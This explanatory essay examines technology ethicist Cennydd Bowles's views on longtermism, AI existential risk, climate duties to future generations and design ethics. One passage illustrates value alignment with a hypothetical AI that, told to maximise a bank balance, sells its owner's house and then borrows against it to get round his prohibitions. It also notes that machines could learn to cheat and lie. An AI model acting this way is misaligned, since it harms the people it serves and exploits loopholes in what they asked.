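# Cennydd Bowles on longtermism and existential risk from AI

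## Who Bowles is, and what longtermism claims

Cennydd Bowles is a British designer and technology ethicist. He spent about two decades designing websites and apps, and for much of the past ten years he has written and taught about design ethics, the study of the moral choices involved in designing products and services. Longtermism is the view in moral philosophy that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Many longtermists regard advanced AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. Many people who study technology ethics work instead on harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and fabricated information.

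### Career

Bowles took a physics degree and then a master's in information technology, where he got hooked on human-computer interaction through modules on the subject, according to Creative Bloq's *Cennydd Bowles on designing for Twitter*. He worked for the government for five years as a "web person", ran interface design at the price-comparison site uSwitch from 2007, and spent three years at the design agency Clearleft. In May 2012 he joined Twitter, which was looking for its first designer outside the United States. He built up a London design team of six and worked on a redesign of TweetDeck, a Twitter client whose main users at the time were journalists.

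His book *Future Ethics* came out on 25 September 2018. Deceptive Patterns' *Future Ethics*, an entry in a reading list on manipulative design, describes it as practical advice for designers and product managers based on modern ethical theory. He then worked as a consultant. Machine Ethics Podcast's *28. Future Ethics with Cennydd Bowles* lists training workshops for clients including the Financial Times and Capital One, and methods including speculative design, in which designers mock up products from imagined futures so that people can argue about them. He was also a principal technology adviser at the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, according to ooh.directory's *Cennydd Bowles · Writing*. For the Mozilla Foundation, he investigated how Microsoft used design to steer people's choice of browser, and Mozilla Foundation's *Cennydd Bowles* dates the resulting report to January 2024.

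By early 2024, Bowles was moving into academia, and he wrote on his home page that he expected to graduate that year with a master's in practical ethics from Oxford. The University of Oxford lists his research interests as design ethics, technology and AI, and robot rights. He spent the first half of 2024 on a Fulbright award at Elon University in North Carolina, where he taught a course called Ethics in Interactive Media. In November 2025, introducing a talk about why he was leaving the technology industry, he said the reason was disillusionment, not burnout (Bowles, 2025, *Exit Interview #2*). He announced in his NowNext newsletter that he would next do a philosophy PhD at Leeds on whether deception and manipulation are morally permissible in AI-generated design.

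### What longtermists claim

Bowles came to ethics through digital products that people were already using, whereas longtermism grew out of effective altruism, a charity movement founded by the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Effective altruism uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of helping others. Its first concerns were poverty in the global South and the treatment of animals in factory farms, as the philosopher Alice Crary recounts in a hostile history, *The toxic ideology of longtermism*. The interest in extinction had a separate origin. Nick Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" in 2002 and set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, according to Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021), and longtermism then became one of effective altruism's main ideas. Bowles later studied at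 Oxford, but that doesn't show what he thought of these ideas.

MacAskill made the case for longtermism to a general audience in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, the wellbeing researcher Michael Plant sets out the argument's three premises: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better. MacAskill thinks these premises are simple and not especially controversial, but he holds that "taking them seriously amounts to a moral revolution".

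Longtermists usually read the first premise as saying that future people count equally, so that a death in a thousand years is as bad as a death tomorrow. Economists often discount later benefits by a fixed percentage a year. If lives were discounted at one per cent a year, one life today would count as much as about 21,000 lives a thousand years from now. The second premise is a claim about numbers, and it requires only that a very long future be possible. The third is a claim about cause and effect, and it is the hardest to check. The view has opponents at Oxford itself. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024), who work at the university's centre for practical ethics, object to two of MacAskill's arguments.

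Strong longtermism goes further, holding that effects on the far future are the most important consideration in our most important choices. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, who gave the thesis its standard form, divide it into a claim about value and a claim about duty. The first is that far-future effects matter most to how good our options are, and the second is that they matter most to what we ought to do. Someone could accept the first and reject the second, for example by holding that we owe special duties to people now alive, regardless of the total value at stake.

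At the other end is the ordinary belief that we owe something to later generations, which hardly anyone disputes. The usual example is climate policy. Clover (2022), in *William MacAskill*, points out that most people who worry about the climate would agree that cutting carbon emissions protects both the living and their descendants, and MacAskill himself uses decarbonisation as a yardstick for longtermist action. So a person can argue hard for future generations without being a longtermist. The time span they have in mind often helps to show whether they are one. In *Futures Studies and IS*, an editorial for an information-systems journal, Bowles, Niederman and Van Slyke (2026) urge researchers in that field to adopt longer horizons, but the futures studies they recommend deal with "the years and decades to come", whereas MacAskill's book is subtitled *A Million-Year View*.

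### The expected-lives sum

What carries people from the mild premises to startling conclusions is a piece of arithmetic. Suppose that 10^14 people, a hundred trillion, might live in the future. That is about how many there would be if the present 130 million or so births a year went on for 770,000 years. Now suppose that some project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. The expected number of lives saved is the number at stake times the change in probability:

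10^14 × 10^-6 = 10^8

That comes to an expected hundred million lives, which is an average over two outcomes. The project almost certainly makes no difference, but there is one chance in a million that it saves everybody who would ever have lived.

If the project costs $10 million and an ordinary health charity can save a life for $5,000, giving the same money to the charity would save 2,000 people. The extinction project would save 50,000 times as many in expectation. It would still match the charity if it cut the risk by only two in a hundred billion.

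Bostrom made the argument in this form in 2013, in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority". He multiplied 10^16 future lives on Earth by a risk reduction of one millionth of one percentage point and got the same hundred million. Other versions use far larger populations. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a critique on the philosopher Rupert Read's website, opens with 10^45 digital people living in computer simulations across the Milky Way. With a population that large, almost any reduction in risk, however small, has an enormous expected benefit.

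The multiplication is sound, so the disagreement is about its inputs. Discounting future lives is one way to reduce the result. At one per cent a year, an endless stream of future births is worth about 13 billion present lives, and the one-in-a-million project saves the equivalent of 13,000. That still beats the health programme, but by a much smaller margin.

The sum also counts every missing life as a loss, though a person who never exists may not have lost anything. MacAskill accepts that counting lives this way is controversial but argues that the alternatives are worse, according to the review of *What We Owe The Future* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. On the rival view, an act is bad only if it is bad for someone. Extinction would then be terrible for the people it killed, but most of the 10^14 lives would no longer count in the sum.

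The probability is the weakest input. The historian Roland Wenzlhuemer argues in *Dreaming in millennia* that longtermists cannot bridge the gap between an action now and its consequences thousands of years away. The break-even figure is a cut of two in a hundred billion, which no study could distinguish from no effect or from a small increase in the danger. A longtermist can answer that not knowing the exact figure is no reason to treat it as zero, and that some risks are large enough to work on without such precision. That answer is fair for a large and near danger, but much weaker for a speculative project whose whole case is the size of the future population.

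Adding up wellbeing across everyone who might exist is an idea from utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing. Bowles disagrees with utilitarianism's main assumptions. People who aren't utilitarians can still care about extinction, but adding up wellbeing this way is most compelling to those who already judge acts by total wellbeing.

### Why AI, and why the objections

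This calculation favours reducing extinction risk in general. To choose among risks, effective altruists ask how important, tractable and neglected each problem is, and many of them rated AI highly on these criteria. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at about one in ten, compared with one in a thousand for nuclear war. These figures were his judgements, not measurements, but if they are even roughly right, a cut of one in a million is a tiny fraction of the danger. AI also presented a definite technical problem, value alignment, which is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually want and value. For years few researchers studied it. Effective altruists put money and careers into the field now called AI safety.

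The case for taking extinction seriously does not depend on longtermism, though people often hold both views. Even if we count only the eight billion or so people alive today, reducing the chance that they all die by one in a million saves about 8,000 expected lives, four times as many as the imaginary health programme saved. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone within a few decades has reason enough to worry for the sake of people already alive. So a remark about AI threatening humanity, from Bowles or anyone else, does not show that the speaker is a longtermist.

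The argument reached the public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. Two months later hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* notes that Stephen Hawking and others had already voiced the worry in 2014.

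Many scholars of AI ethics were unimpressed by the pause letter. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, responded within days. They argued that AI was already causing harm, that the companies building and deploying it were responsible, and that talk of imaginary future minds drew attention away from this. In 2016, for example, the news organisation ProPublica had examined COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated Black people as high risk almost twice as often as white people.

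Part of this objection is about who gains. In *Against jackpot longtermism*, the political scientist Dave Karpf does not mind longtermism as a thought experiment, but he is troubled that it has come to look like a social movement popular with rich technologists such as Elon Musk. He wants people to ask who is promoting it and to what end. Crary was still making a related charge in April 2026, in a talk in the Netherlands titled *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*.

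Defenders of longtermism complain that critics lump different people together. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* takes its name from an acronym that Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use to group longtermism and effective altruism with transhumanism and several other movements. The article defines longtermism modestly, as the belief that effects on the long-term future are one of the most important considerations in ethics. Someone who holds only that belief need not ignore a biased court algorithm. But under strong longtermism, if a hundred million expected lives are at stake, hardly any present harm can outweigh them. This is probably why the critics attacked the calculation and the people who use it, rather than just asking for a larger share of the budget.

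Moral argument cannot settle whether alarm about extinction takes attention from present harms, because that is a factual question. Public worry about AI might just as well help both causes.

### Bowles's record on these questions

Bowles has made short remarks on all this, mostly in passing, to designers, students and readers of his blog. Some are in *Future Ethics* and in a 2019 conference talk, *Future Ethics with Cennydd Bowles at SustainableUX*. In *Artificial intelligence*, the web designer Brad Frost quotes a passage from an essay in which Bowles asks whether AIs smarter than us would value human life. In 2024 people at Elon asked Bowles whether AI was an existential threat, and he wrote afterwards that he was surprised to find himself "prevaricating". His blog posts about that year, and those that followed in early 2025, mention neither longtermism nor effective altruism by name.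 Readers have to infer his view of either from what he wrote about related subjects.

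## Future Ethics and duties to future people, 2018 to 2022

Most of what Bowles has said about people outside a transaction comes from *Future Ethics* and the talks he gave in 2019, soon after it came out. He opened one of these talks, at the SustainableUX conference, with a story about British officials in India who were worried about the number of snakes and offered a bounty for cobra hides. People began breeding cobras to collect the bounty. When the officials found out and cancelled the scheme, the breeders released their now worthless snakes, leaving India with more wild cobras than before. The story may be a legend, as historians have found little evidence for it, though a bounty on rats in French-ruled Hanoi in 1902 went wrong in much the same way.

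Bowles concluded from this that a consequence can be unintended but still foreseeable. The officials did not want more snakes, but they could have asked how people would respond to the money. In *Future Ethics with Cennydd Bowles*, an episode of the Machine Ethics podcast, Byford and Bowles (2019) also discussed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing a harm as a side effect can be permissible even when causing it on purpose would be wrong. A technology company might hope to use that doctrine to excuse the harm it causes. Bowles told the SustainableUX audience that the industry's mistakes may have involved no malice, but they did involve "plenty of negligence".

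### Who counts as a stakeholder

In 2018 Bowles told CustomerThink, a business website, that the best first step for executives was to broaden their idea of who a stakeholder is. Teams usually list the people who can affect their project, such as colleagues, regulators and partners. Bowles wants them to list the people the project can affect as well. His example is Airbnb, which he thinks works very well for hosts and guests. But the neighbours get new strangers next door every few days, and the rentals help push up local housing costs. A team following his advice would include those neighbours from the start and work out how the project could harm them.

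It would then set society's needs beside the user's. Bowles includes abstract goods here, and suggests that people at Facebook might have tried explicitly to protect democracy and press freedom in their design work. He offers no formula for weighing a neighbour's sleep against a guest's cheap room. In a passage that Frost quotes from the book, Bowles denies that anyone can "simply crank the handle" of an ethical theory to get an answer.

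To anticipate misuse, he adapts the persona, a fictional profile of a typical user that designers refer to as they work. His "persona non grata" is a hacker, troll or harasser. The team lists what this person wants from the product, then designs it to stop them from getting it. To represent people the product might hurt by accident, he prefers real participants, especially from vulnerable groups, to invented ones. He also wants activists in the studio before release. He borrows the idea of a "designated dissenter", a team member who takes a turn at challenging the others' assumptions. If a form asks for marital status, the dissenter might play someone going through a messy divorce who demands to know why the company needs that information.

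A team can find less obvious effects by building what Bowles calls a "provocatype", a prototype meant to start an argument. The Incredible Machine, a Dutch design firm, made a two-metre charging station for electric cars in a future where energy is scarce. Drivers tap a card and an algorithm decides who charges first. The designers also made the cards, including one that gives a doctor top priority and one that gives someone on probation a capped supply and a low place in the queue. Holding the probation card makes it easier to see how an energy-saving system could entrench inequality.

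Everyone in these exercises is already alive, though the method does not exclude future people. In Mind the Product's *Spotify, crypto, and ethics* (2022), a podcast interview, Bowles extended the list to animals and the planet. In *Building Better Worlds* (2019), a talk at the Camp Digital conference, he urged designers to replace "the crutch of empathy" with real inclusion, by letting communities at risk from climate change create their own solutions. That approach is difficult to apply to people who do not exist yet, because nobody can invite them to take part and someone has to stand in for them.

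The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo has developed a way of doing this called "future design", which he describes in the RSA's *Future Forebearers* (2021). Some participants speak as members of an imaginary future generation, an idea he took from an account of Iroquois leaders making decisions as if they lived seven generations later. Bowles's toolkit includes a similar exercise, John Rawls's veil of ignorance, which asks people to design a system without knowing what place they will have in it. Bowles gives the example of a welfare programme that should seem fair to taxpayers, claimants and administrators. In Rawls's version, people behind the veil also don't know which generation they belong to. A design team that adds this condition has to accept the product's consequences in 2100 as well as this year.

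### The climate argument

Bowles comes closest to a theory of duties to future people when he talks about climate change. *Future Ethics* has a chapter called "Software Is Heating The World", and at SustainableUX he mentioned that "thirsty" data centres and aggressive upgrade cycles could add to the problem. He made the full case at Camp Digital in June 2019, on the day the British government announced its target of net zero emissions by 2050.

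By then the world had warmed by about 1.1°C. At 1.5°C, he said, five million square kilometres of permafrost would melt by 2300, half the world's population would face a severe heatwave every 20 years, and 130 million people would be exposed to severe drought. Global GDP per head would fall by 8 per cent. At 3°C he expected crop failures and geopolitical breakdown, with countries fighting over what was left. Warming of 5°C would wipe out cities such as Miami and Shanghai, create around 100 million climate refugees and turn society into "a naked fight for survival". He told the audience that the world might be heading for 5°C, but *Hope In the Anthropocene*, an essay version of the argument, calls that outcome unlikely.

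He blamed designers for part of this, telling the magazine Offscreen that they still assume the answer to the world's problems is "more products, more technology, and more stuff". People replace their phones every couple of years in pursuit of new apps, and companies sell connected devices with batteries that nobody can replace. He also said that data centres emit as much greenhouse gas as aviation, and in the 2022 interview he put their share at about 2 per cent of the world total. That figure looks too high. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres and data networks together produced about 1 per cent of energy-related emissions in 2020, and common estimates for the whole digital sector, including phones and laptops, are nearer to 2 per cent.

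Bowles mostly looked decades ahead. He mentioned "future generations" once at Camp Digital, as people who would live with climate change as a constant backdrop, and he called climate the moral issue of "our generation and probably our century". The permafrost figure is the only one that reaches past 2100. When Mind the Product's interviewers asked for his long-term vision in 2022, he took the future to mean "the next 30 years or so", and most of the people who will be alive at the end of that period had already been born.

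Bowles's moral argument rests partly on responsibility for harm. He called designers "entirely complicit" in the climate crisis, and he included digital workers even though they deal in information rather than landfill. He acknowledged in an interview for the series *Changemakers* that blame is hard to assign, because modern products combine so many layers of hardware and software that responsibility gets diluted and everyone blames someone else. He also appeals to justice, since he expects climate change to worsen racism, poverty and war.

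At the end of the essay, Bowles writes that people may lose the fight but have "a moral obligation to try", and he quotes the activist Kelly Hayes asking who we want to be at the end of the world. Her question is about character, and it would still apply if trying made no difference to the outcome. It fits virtue ethics, which judges people by their moral character, much better than it fits utilitarianism. At SustainableUX, Bowles had complained that utilitarianism turns people into number crunchers and could let a 99 per cent majority exile the other 1 per cent.

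### A worked example

Bowles was worried about Bitcoin's sustainability in 2018, and by 2022 he thought that cryptocurrencies using "proof of work" should be illegal because of the ecological damage. In these systems, computers race to solve a puzzle by trial and error, and the winner adds the next batch of transactions and earns new coins. The enormous computing power this takes makes cheating expensive, but honest participants have to use it too. Under the alternative, "proof of stake", participants put up coins as a deposit, which they lose if they cheat, and the software picks one of them at random to add the next batch. Ethereum's developers had been promising for years to switch the currency, the second-largest, to this system, and Bowles responded, "Call me when it happens."

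Suppose Ethereum's developers in early 2022 were choosing between switching that year and waiting two more years. If they considered only the interests of users and the people who ran the machines, waiting looked prudent. Payments worked either way, a botched switch could lose people's savings, and switching would make the machines' owners lose their investment.

Now add people later in the century. The Crypto Carbon Ratings Institute put the network's emissions before the switch at about 11 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. In 2021 the economist Daniel Bressler estimated that, if the world did little to cut emissions, every 4,434 tonnes emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death from heat by 2100. Putting the two together gives:

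11,000,000 ÷ 4,434 ≈ 2,500 deaths for each year of operation

A two-year delay would therefore kill about 5,000 people. The estimate is rough, and some of the victims are already alive. But those not yet born would get nothing from Ethereum's payments in 2022, and they could not sell coins or complain. If their interests count, the developers needed a very good reason to wait. Ethereum switched in September 2022, seven months after the interview, and the institute estimated that its electricity use fell by more than 99.9 per cent.

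Bowles did not make this calculation or mention future generations when he discussed cryptocurrency. He also thought proof of stake would leave the currencies' extreme inequality in place.

### How this duty differs from the longtermist one

The 2,500 deaths are an expected number, like the hundred million lives in the longtermist sum, and no one will be able to trace a particular death to Ethereum. But we know more about the effects of emissions. Extra carbon dioxide warms the planet, and although Bressler's figure could be several times too high or too low, hardly anyone who studies the subject thinks the true effect is a benefit. The developers could also see which decision caused the emissions and how to stop them. We have no such assurance about a speculative project to cut extinction risk by one in a million.

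In Bowles's view, designers are responsible first for what they build, whereas longtermists work wherever they think they can do the most good, whether or not they helped cause the problem. Under strong longtermism, a developer who had just saved 5,000 lives by switching early might still have chosen the wrong career.

Longtermists can reply that a duty to future people has no obvious cut-off date. In *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill argues that people thousands of years away matter just as people thousands of miles away do. This is hard to dispute given Bowles's own figures. If melting permafrost matters to people living in 2300, it must also matter to people living in 2301, and the same reasoning applies to every later year. His 30-year horizon is a sensible limit on what designers can foresee, but the suffering of people who live beyond it still counts.

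I don't think this reply fully supports the longtermist's conclusion, though. If Bowles accepts the reply, he has to care about anyone his industry's emissions will hurt, however distant, but he doesn't have to count people who never come into existence as losses, which the longtermist sum requires.

Bowles's side has its own difficulty, the philosopher Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. *What We Owe the Future*, a 2026 essay that shares MacAskill's title, explains it with the example of a climate law. Had governments passed serious legislation in 1990, different couples would have had different children at different times, and the people born in 2050 would be different people. Those who live in the hotter world therefore cannot say that the failure to legislate made them worse off, because otherwise they would not exist. This is a problem for any duty that rests only on harm to particular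 victims. The first of the ethical tests Bowles teaches, "What if everyone did what I'm about to do?", avoids it because the test does not need a particular victim.

The two duties often recommend the same thing, as with decarbonisation, and a review of MacAskill's book in The Conversation suggests that the same may be true of safer AI. According to Time, MacAskill puts the chance that civilisation ends through extinction or collapse this century at 1 per cent or more, so not all the longtermists' probabilities are tiny. Bowles and the longtermists disagree more sharply about priorities. Bowles put climate first, whereas Ord put the existential risk from climate change over the next century at about one in a thousand, a hundredth of his figure for AI. Five degrees of warming would be horrific, but longtermists would ask whether the survivors could rebuild, and many of them think they could.

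Bowles can sound like a longtermist when he ranks problems. At Camp Digital he compared worrying about algorithmic bias, addiction or privacy to worrying about cholesterol while clutching a stab wound. He also praised a satirical paper in which three University of Washington scholars take an algorithm that picks old people to be mulched into food and make it fair, accountable and transparent without questioning the mulching. Critics of longtermism object when people use a larger threat to give present harms lower priority, and in 2019 Bowles was doing that himself with climate change.

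### Weapons, jobs and superintelligence

He gave advanced AI much less attention. *Future Ethics* has a section on autonomous war in a chapter that is otherwise largely about surveillance and security. A later chapter on automation and work, "No Cash, No Jobs, No Hope?", also covers machine consciousness and personhood, and ends with a section called "Superintelligence and doomsdays". The book's publicity lists autonomous war and a post-work future among its dystopias but does not mention superintelligence. The topic's place in the book suggests that it was not among Bowles's main concerns.

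In a talk at Camp Digital, Bowles described international efforts to ban autonomous weapons as patchy. He saw a good chance that countries would find the weapons abhorrent only until their enemies used them, which would start an arms race. He also said a small group might use cheap drones to terrorise a population. He thought such futures were avoidable because governments could still restrict or abandon the technology, whereas some climate damage was already certain. In a talk at SustainableUX, he warned that automation could "ravage the world of work" and deepen inequality.

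In the same talk he said that advanced AI could force people to redefine what it means to be a person. This concern is about the moral status of humans and machines, and he did not mention AI wiping anyone out. *Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, The Digital Life's programme notes for a podcast interview with Bowles about the book, dismisses talk of machines smarter than humans as entertaining science fiction that distracts from "the real ethical issues". Those are the hosts' words, and Bowles may not have agreed with them.

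## Long-term AI questions in his essays and teaching, 2023 and 2024

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within months many people were asking questions that Bowles had left to the end of a late chapter of *Future Ethics*. He returned to them in several short essays credited to him on ethical.net, a website about ethical living. In *Artificial intelligence: who owns the future?* he refers to "the late Gordon Moore", the chip-maker who died on 24 March 2023, and Frost linked to the essay on 19 June. It therefore came out between those dates, at about the same time as the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction.

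### From biased data to smarter machines

Bowles starts with bias. An AI that learns from past arrests and sentences also learns the prejudices of the police and the courts. His main example is COMPAS, American software that predicts reoffending, though he notes that people still dispute ProPublica's findings about it. He also mentions Joy Buolamwini, an MIT researcher who had to wear a white mask before a recognition system could detect her face. He thinks statistical fixes have limits, because someone has to define fairness first, and making a system fairer by one definition often makes it less fair by another.

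A simplified version of the COMPAS dispute shows how this happens. In one group of 100 defendants, 50 will reoffend, and the software labels 50 people high-risk, 30 of them correctly. In another group of 100, 20 will reoffend, and the software labels 20 people high-risk, 12 of them correctly. The label is right 60 per cent of the time in both groups. But the software wrongly labels 20 of the 50 people who won't reoffend in the first group (40 per cent), and only 8 of the 80 in the second (10 per cent). COMPAS's maker defended the software on the accuracy of the label, while ProPublica criticised its effect on people who didn't reoffend. When groups reoffend at different rates, imperfect software can meet both standards only by missing a larger share of the real reoffenders in one group, which is unfair in a different way.

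Bowles says the best explanation available from most AI systems is a series of numbers from inside a neural network, which mean nothing in isolation. He sees "a fair case" for keeping AI out of decisions about lives and livelihoods until these explanations improve. In 2022 he told Mind the Product that people in a democracy have a right to demand justification for decisions about them. He also complains that chatbots invent academic references, a subject he returned to in 2025.

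On privacy, Bowles cites Latanya Sweeney, who found that gender, date of birth and town of residence were enough to identify more than half the US population. Two genders and 80 years of birth dates make about 58,000 combinations, so in a town of 20,000, roughly seven in ten people would have a unique combination if birth dates were spread evenly. Bowles worries that a future AI could match old CCTV footage to a database of faces and reconstruct where people went and whom they met. Data that looks safe now could therefore cause harm later, even without a machine smarter than a person.

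He turns to what he calls "deeper long-term questions" only after this. He asks what we should automate, and whether a human should always make life-and-death decisions in war. He asks how people will earn a living, or find meaning, if AI eliminates their jobs. He also asks whether AIs that surpass our own intelligence, if we ever build them, will share our values, including the value we place on human life. He gives this last question one sentence and doesn't estimate how likely such machines are.

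Bowles wants "democratic debate" on these questions. He says "a tiny cluster of AI firms", often funded by the world's richest people, now makes the decisions. He supports regulation but thinks politicians are moving slowly because they see AI as a source of economic growth. He also thinks regulation is never enough on its own, so he urges readers to ask how their schools, employers, police and armed forces use AI, and to press those in power to justify it.

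Gebru and her colleagues shared his complaint about corporate power that spring, but they considered talk of future minds a distraction. Bowles argued that those minds were another reason to take decisions away from the companies. Signatories of the extinction statement included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose power he wanted to reduce.

His remedy suits some of these problems better than others. Parents can ask about software in a school because they know the school is there. But a dangerous AI might emerge inside a company's laboratory before anyone outside knew it existed, and questioning the local police would not reveal it. Regulation could help, but only if inspectors had access to systems before their release. Democratic debate, like Bowles's design workshops, cannot include people who do not exist yet.

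### Teaching machines what not to do

Bowles said more about the danger in *Teaching machines right from wrong*, which he probably wrote in December 2023, since he says the EU has "just agreed" its AI Act. Its subject is value alignment, though he doesn't use the term. He begins with the problem that a computer does exactly what you ask. A robot waiter told to serve table eight immediately might throw the food, and an AI trying to earn you money might sell your house.

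Suppose the owner of that house tells the AI to get as much money as possible into a bank account this month. It could cancel some subscriptions and save £40, sell a bicycle for £200, or sell the house for £300,000. If only the bank balance counts, selling the house is by far the best option. If the owner forbids the sale, the AI can borrow £200,000 against the house, and if the owner forbids that too, it can borrow on credit cards. The owner wanted a home and no debts but didn't say so in the instruction. A cleverer AI makes the problem worse because it finds more loopholes.

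Bowles doubts that rules can close every loophole. The first of Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics forbids a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, to let a human come to harm. A robot surgeon would break this law with the first incision. A robot that had to break someone's arm to pull them from a burning car would violate it whether or not it acted. Looser principles might work better, such as creating the most happiness or always helping the worst-off, but ethicists don't agree on which to choose. A policy that makes nine comfortable people much happier and one poor person slightly poorer may be acceptable under the first principle but not the second. Machines could instead learn from human behaviour, but they could then learn to cheat, lie and steal as humans do.

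Bowles says we would ideally train an AI as we raise a child. It would practise on mundane questions, such as whether to wear pyjamas to a funeral or mow the lawn at 3am, and we would give it more freedom as it proved itself. He expects commercial pressure to push AI into serious decisions long before that training is complete. He quotes the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who predicts that most companies will prefer an AI that puts shareholder value first. Bowles thinks robot morality will come mostly from trial and error, with "small wins and occasionally terrible mistakes".

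Bowles ends by warning that an advanced AI without moral guardrails or experience "could be profoundly dangerous", but he does not predict extinction. Skynet, which launches the world's nuclear weapons, comes from a film, while the dangers he describes as real are chatbots that explain how to make napalm, obscene images of children, and medical, military or security robots that could badly hurt people.

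His forecast of trial and error also separates him from people who worry mainly about existential risk. Bostrom argued in his 2002 paper on the subject that trial and error cannot work for such risks, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. Bowles was predicting trial and error, not recommending it, but he seems to have had in mind mistakes that people could survive and correct.

### Whether an AI can give moral reasons

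In *Could machines help us be more ethical?*, probably from late 2023 or 2024, Bowles considers whether people should ask an AI for moral advice. He can see the appeal, since an AI trained on writing from all over the world could offer an outsider's view, help people notice their own biases, and might even tell them what Confucius would have said. But people could come to depend on it and lose the habit of deciding for themselves. An AI also has nothing at stake when someone follows its bad advice and has to live with the results.

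His main objection is that "Ethics needs reasons". Stealing is wrong because it unjustly deprives someone of their property and violates their rights, and we should keep promises because breaking them damages trust and friendship. Bowles argued that the language models of the time could not give such reasons and mean them. They used probability to "regurgitate and remix" human words, so their explanations might look valid without any understanding behind them. His first instinct as a teacher in 2024 was to ban generative AI because he thought it couldn't yet do the reasoning that moral philosophy requires.

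This is now out of date as a general account of what AI can do. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, which was enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. A year later, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six new problems, enough for a gold medal, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

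A proof is a series of reasoned steps, and software can check that each one follows from those before it. A system that can prove results this hard has done more than string together plausible words. Bowles allowed for this when he wrote that the weakness "may change in time".

His point about moral justification holds in a narrower form. Suppose someone has promised to visit a sick friend but could instead take a shift that would pay for their child's school trip. An AI can construct a valid argument from the premise that promises matter more than money, and another from the opposite premise. A proof-checker cannot determine which premise the person should accept. Human philosophers cannot settle that by calculation either, so the problem is not unique to machines, but it does mean that success in mathematics is weak evidence of good moral judgement.

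Whether an AI understands its own advice also matters less than Bowles suggests. If it points out that the friend has no other visitors, the person can check and weigh that fact, however the AI produced the sentence. Understanding matters more when people trust a recommendation without examining the reasons. Bowles says he would be tempted to listen to a system that understood the world more deeply than he does. But he also holds that "We alone are responsible for our actions", and that would be true however well the machine reasoned.

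### The course at Elon

Bowles built a course for Elon University in 2024, which he described in *American impressions*. It began with safety and bias, then covered ethical theory, persuasive technology, privacy and digital wellbeing. It went on to split AI ethics into short-term and long-term perspectives, and ended with methods for anticipating harm. Although the syllabus included the long term, the assessed work was about products that people already use or soon might. Students wrote essays on biased algorithms, on apps that use "streaks" to keep people coming back, and on whether consent to data collection is valid. They also acted as a Meta ethics committee and reviewed an imaginary feature that used AI to infer who was romantically interested in whom.

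Bowles said he was "prevaricating" at Elon about whether AI was an existential threat partly because people distrust simple answers more as they gain expertise. He also didn't want to be the outsider who gives bold opinions and leaves before facing the consequences. Instead, he talked about risks to watch for and how regulation looks from a country less hostile to it. His hesitation probably reflects real uncertainty, since someone who thought the threat was nonsense could easily have said no.

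That spring he also gave a talk at the University of Washington called *What Could Go Wrong?*, on contemporary and future problems with AI. Bowles writes in *New talk* that he covered red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and rejected the idea that we must choose between regulation and the ethics of the people who build technology. He also called lean and agile "thorns in the side" of practical ethics work. These are popular ways of developing software in which teams release early versions quickly and improve them using feedback. Teams can fix a confusing menu this way, but not a harm that is irreversible.

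The Fulbright Commission listed anticipatory ethics as Bowles's research subject at Elon. His students spent most of their time on current harms, and the long-term questions in his essays include work and weapons as well as superintelligence. Two complaints about anticipatory ethics, which the philosopher Seth Lazar describes in *Anticipatory AI ethics*, therefore don't apply well to Bowles's course. One is that such work neglects current harms for hypothetical ones. The other is that it concentrates on the worst outcomes and so offers no guidance for the more likely futures in which society changes a great deal but survives.

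### What rejecting utilitarianism rules out

Bowles struggled to teach utilitarianism because he disagreed with "its primary assumptions". When he asked audiences which ethical theory convinced them most, he noticed that they tended to disapprove of utilitarian ideas. He attributed this to his own bias showing.

The Ford Pinto, one of the case histories in his course, illustrates the disagreement. The Pinto was a 1970s car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end collision. A Ford memo became notorious along with it, although the memo was about fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. In it, Ford's analysts valued the benefits of a safer design at $49.5 million, counting 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burnt vehicles at $700 each. Fitting an $11 part to 12.5 million vehicles would cost about $137 million, so the calculation favoured leaving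 it out. A utilitarian can object that $200,000 was far too little for a life, while other people object to weighing someone's death against millions of $11 savings, whatever value is put on the life.

Bowles has not said that he rejects longtermism, so this analysis is inference. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* calls effective altruism "utilitarianism-inspired", but someone can reject utilitarianism without rejecting longtermism, because utilitarianism combines several claims: that only consequences make acts right or wrong, that only wellbeing matters in those consequences, that everyone's wellbeing counts equally, and that we should add it all up. Bowles doesn't specify which of these he rejects. He probably accepts equal concern in some form, since he wants designers to consider strangers and animals. His earlier complaint about turning people into number crunchers suggests that he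 objects to adding up wellbeing.

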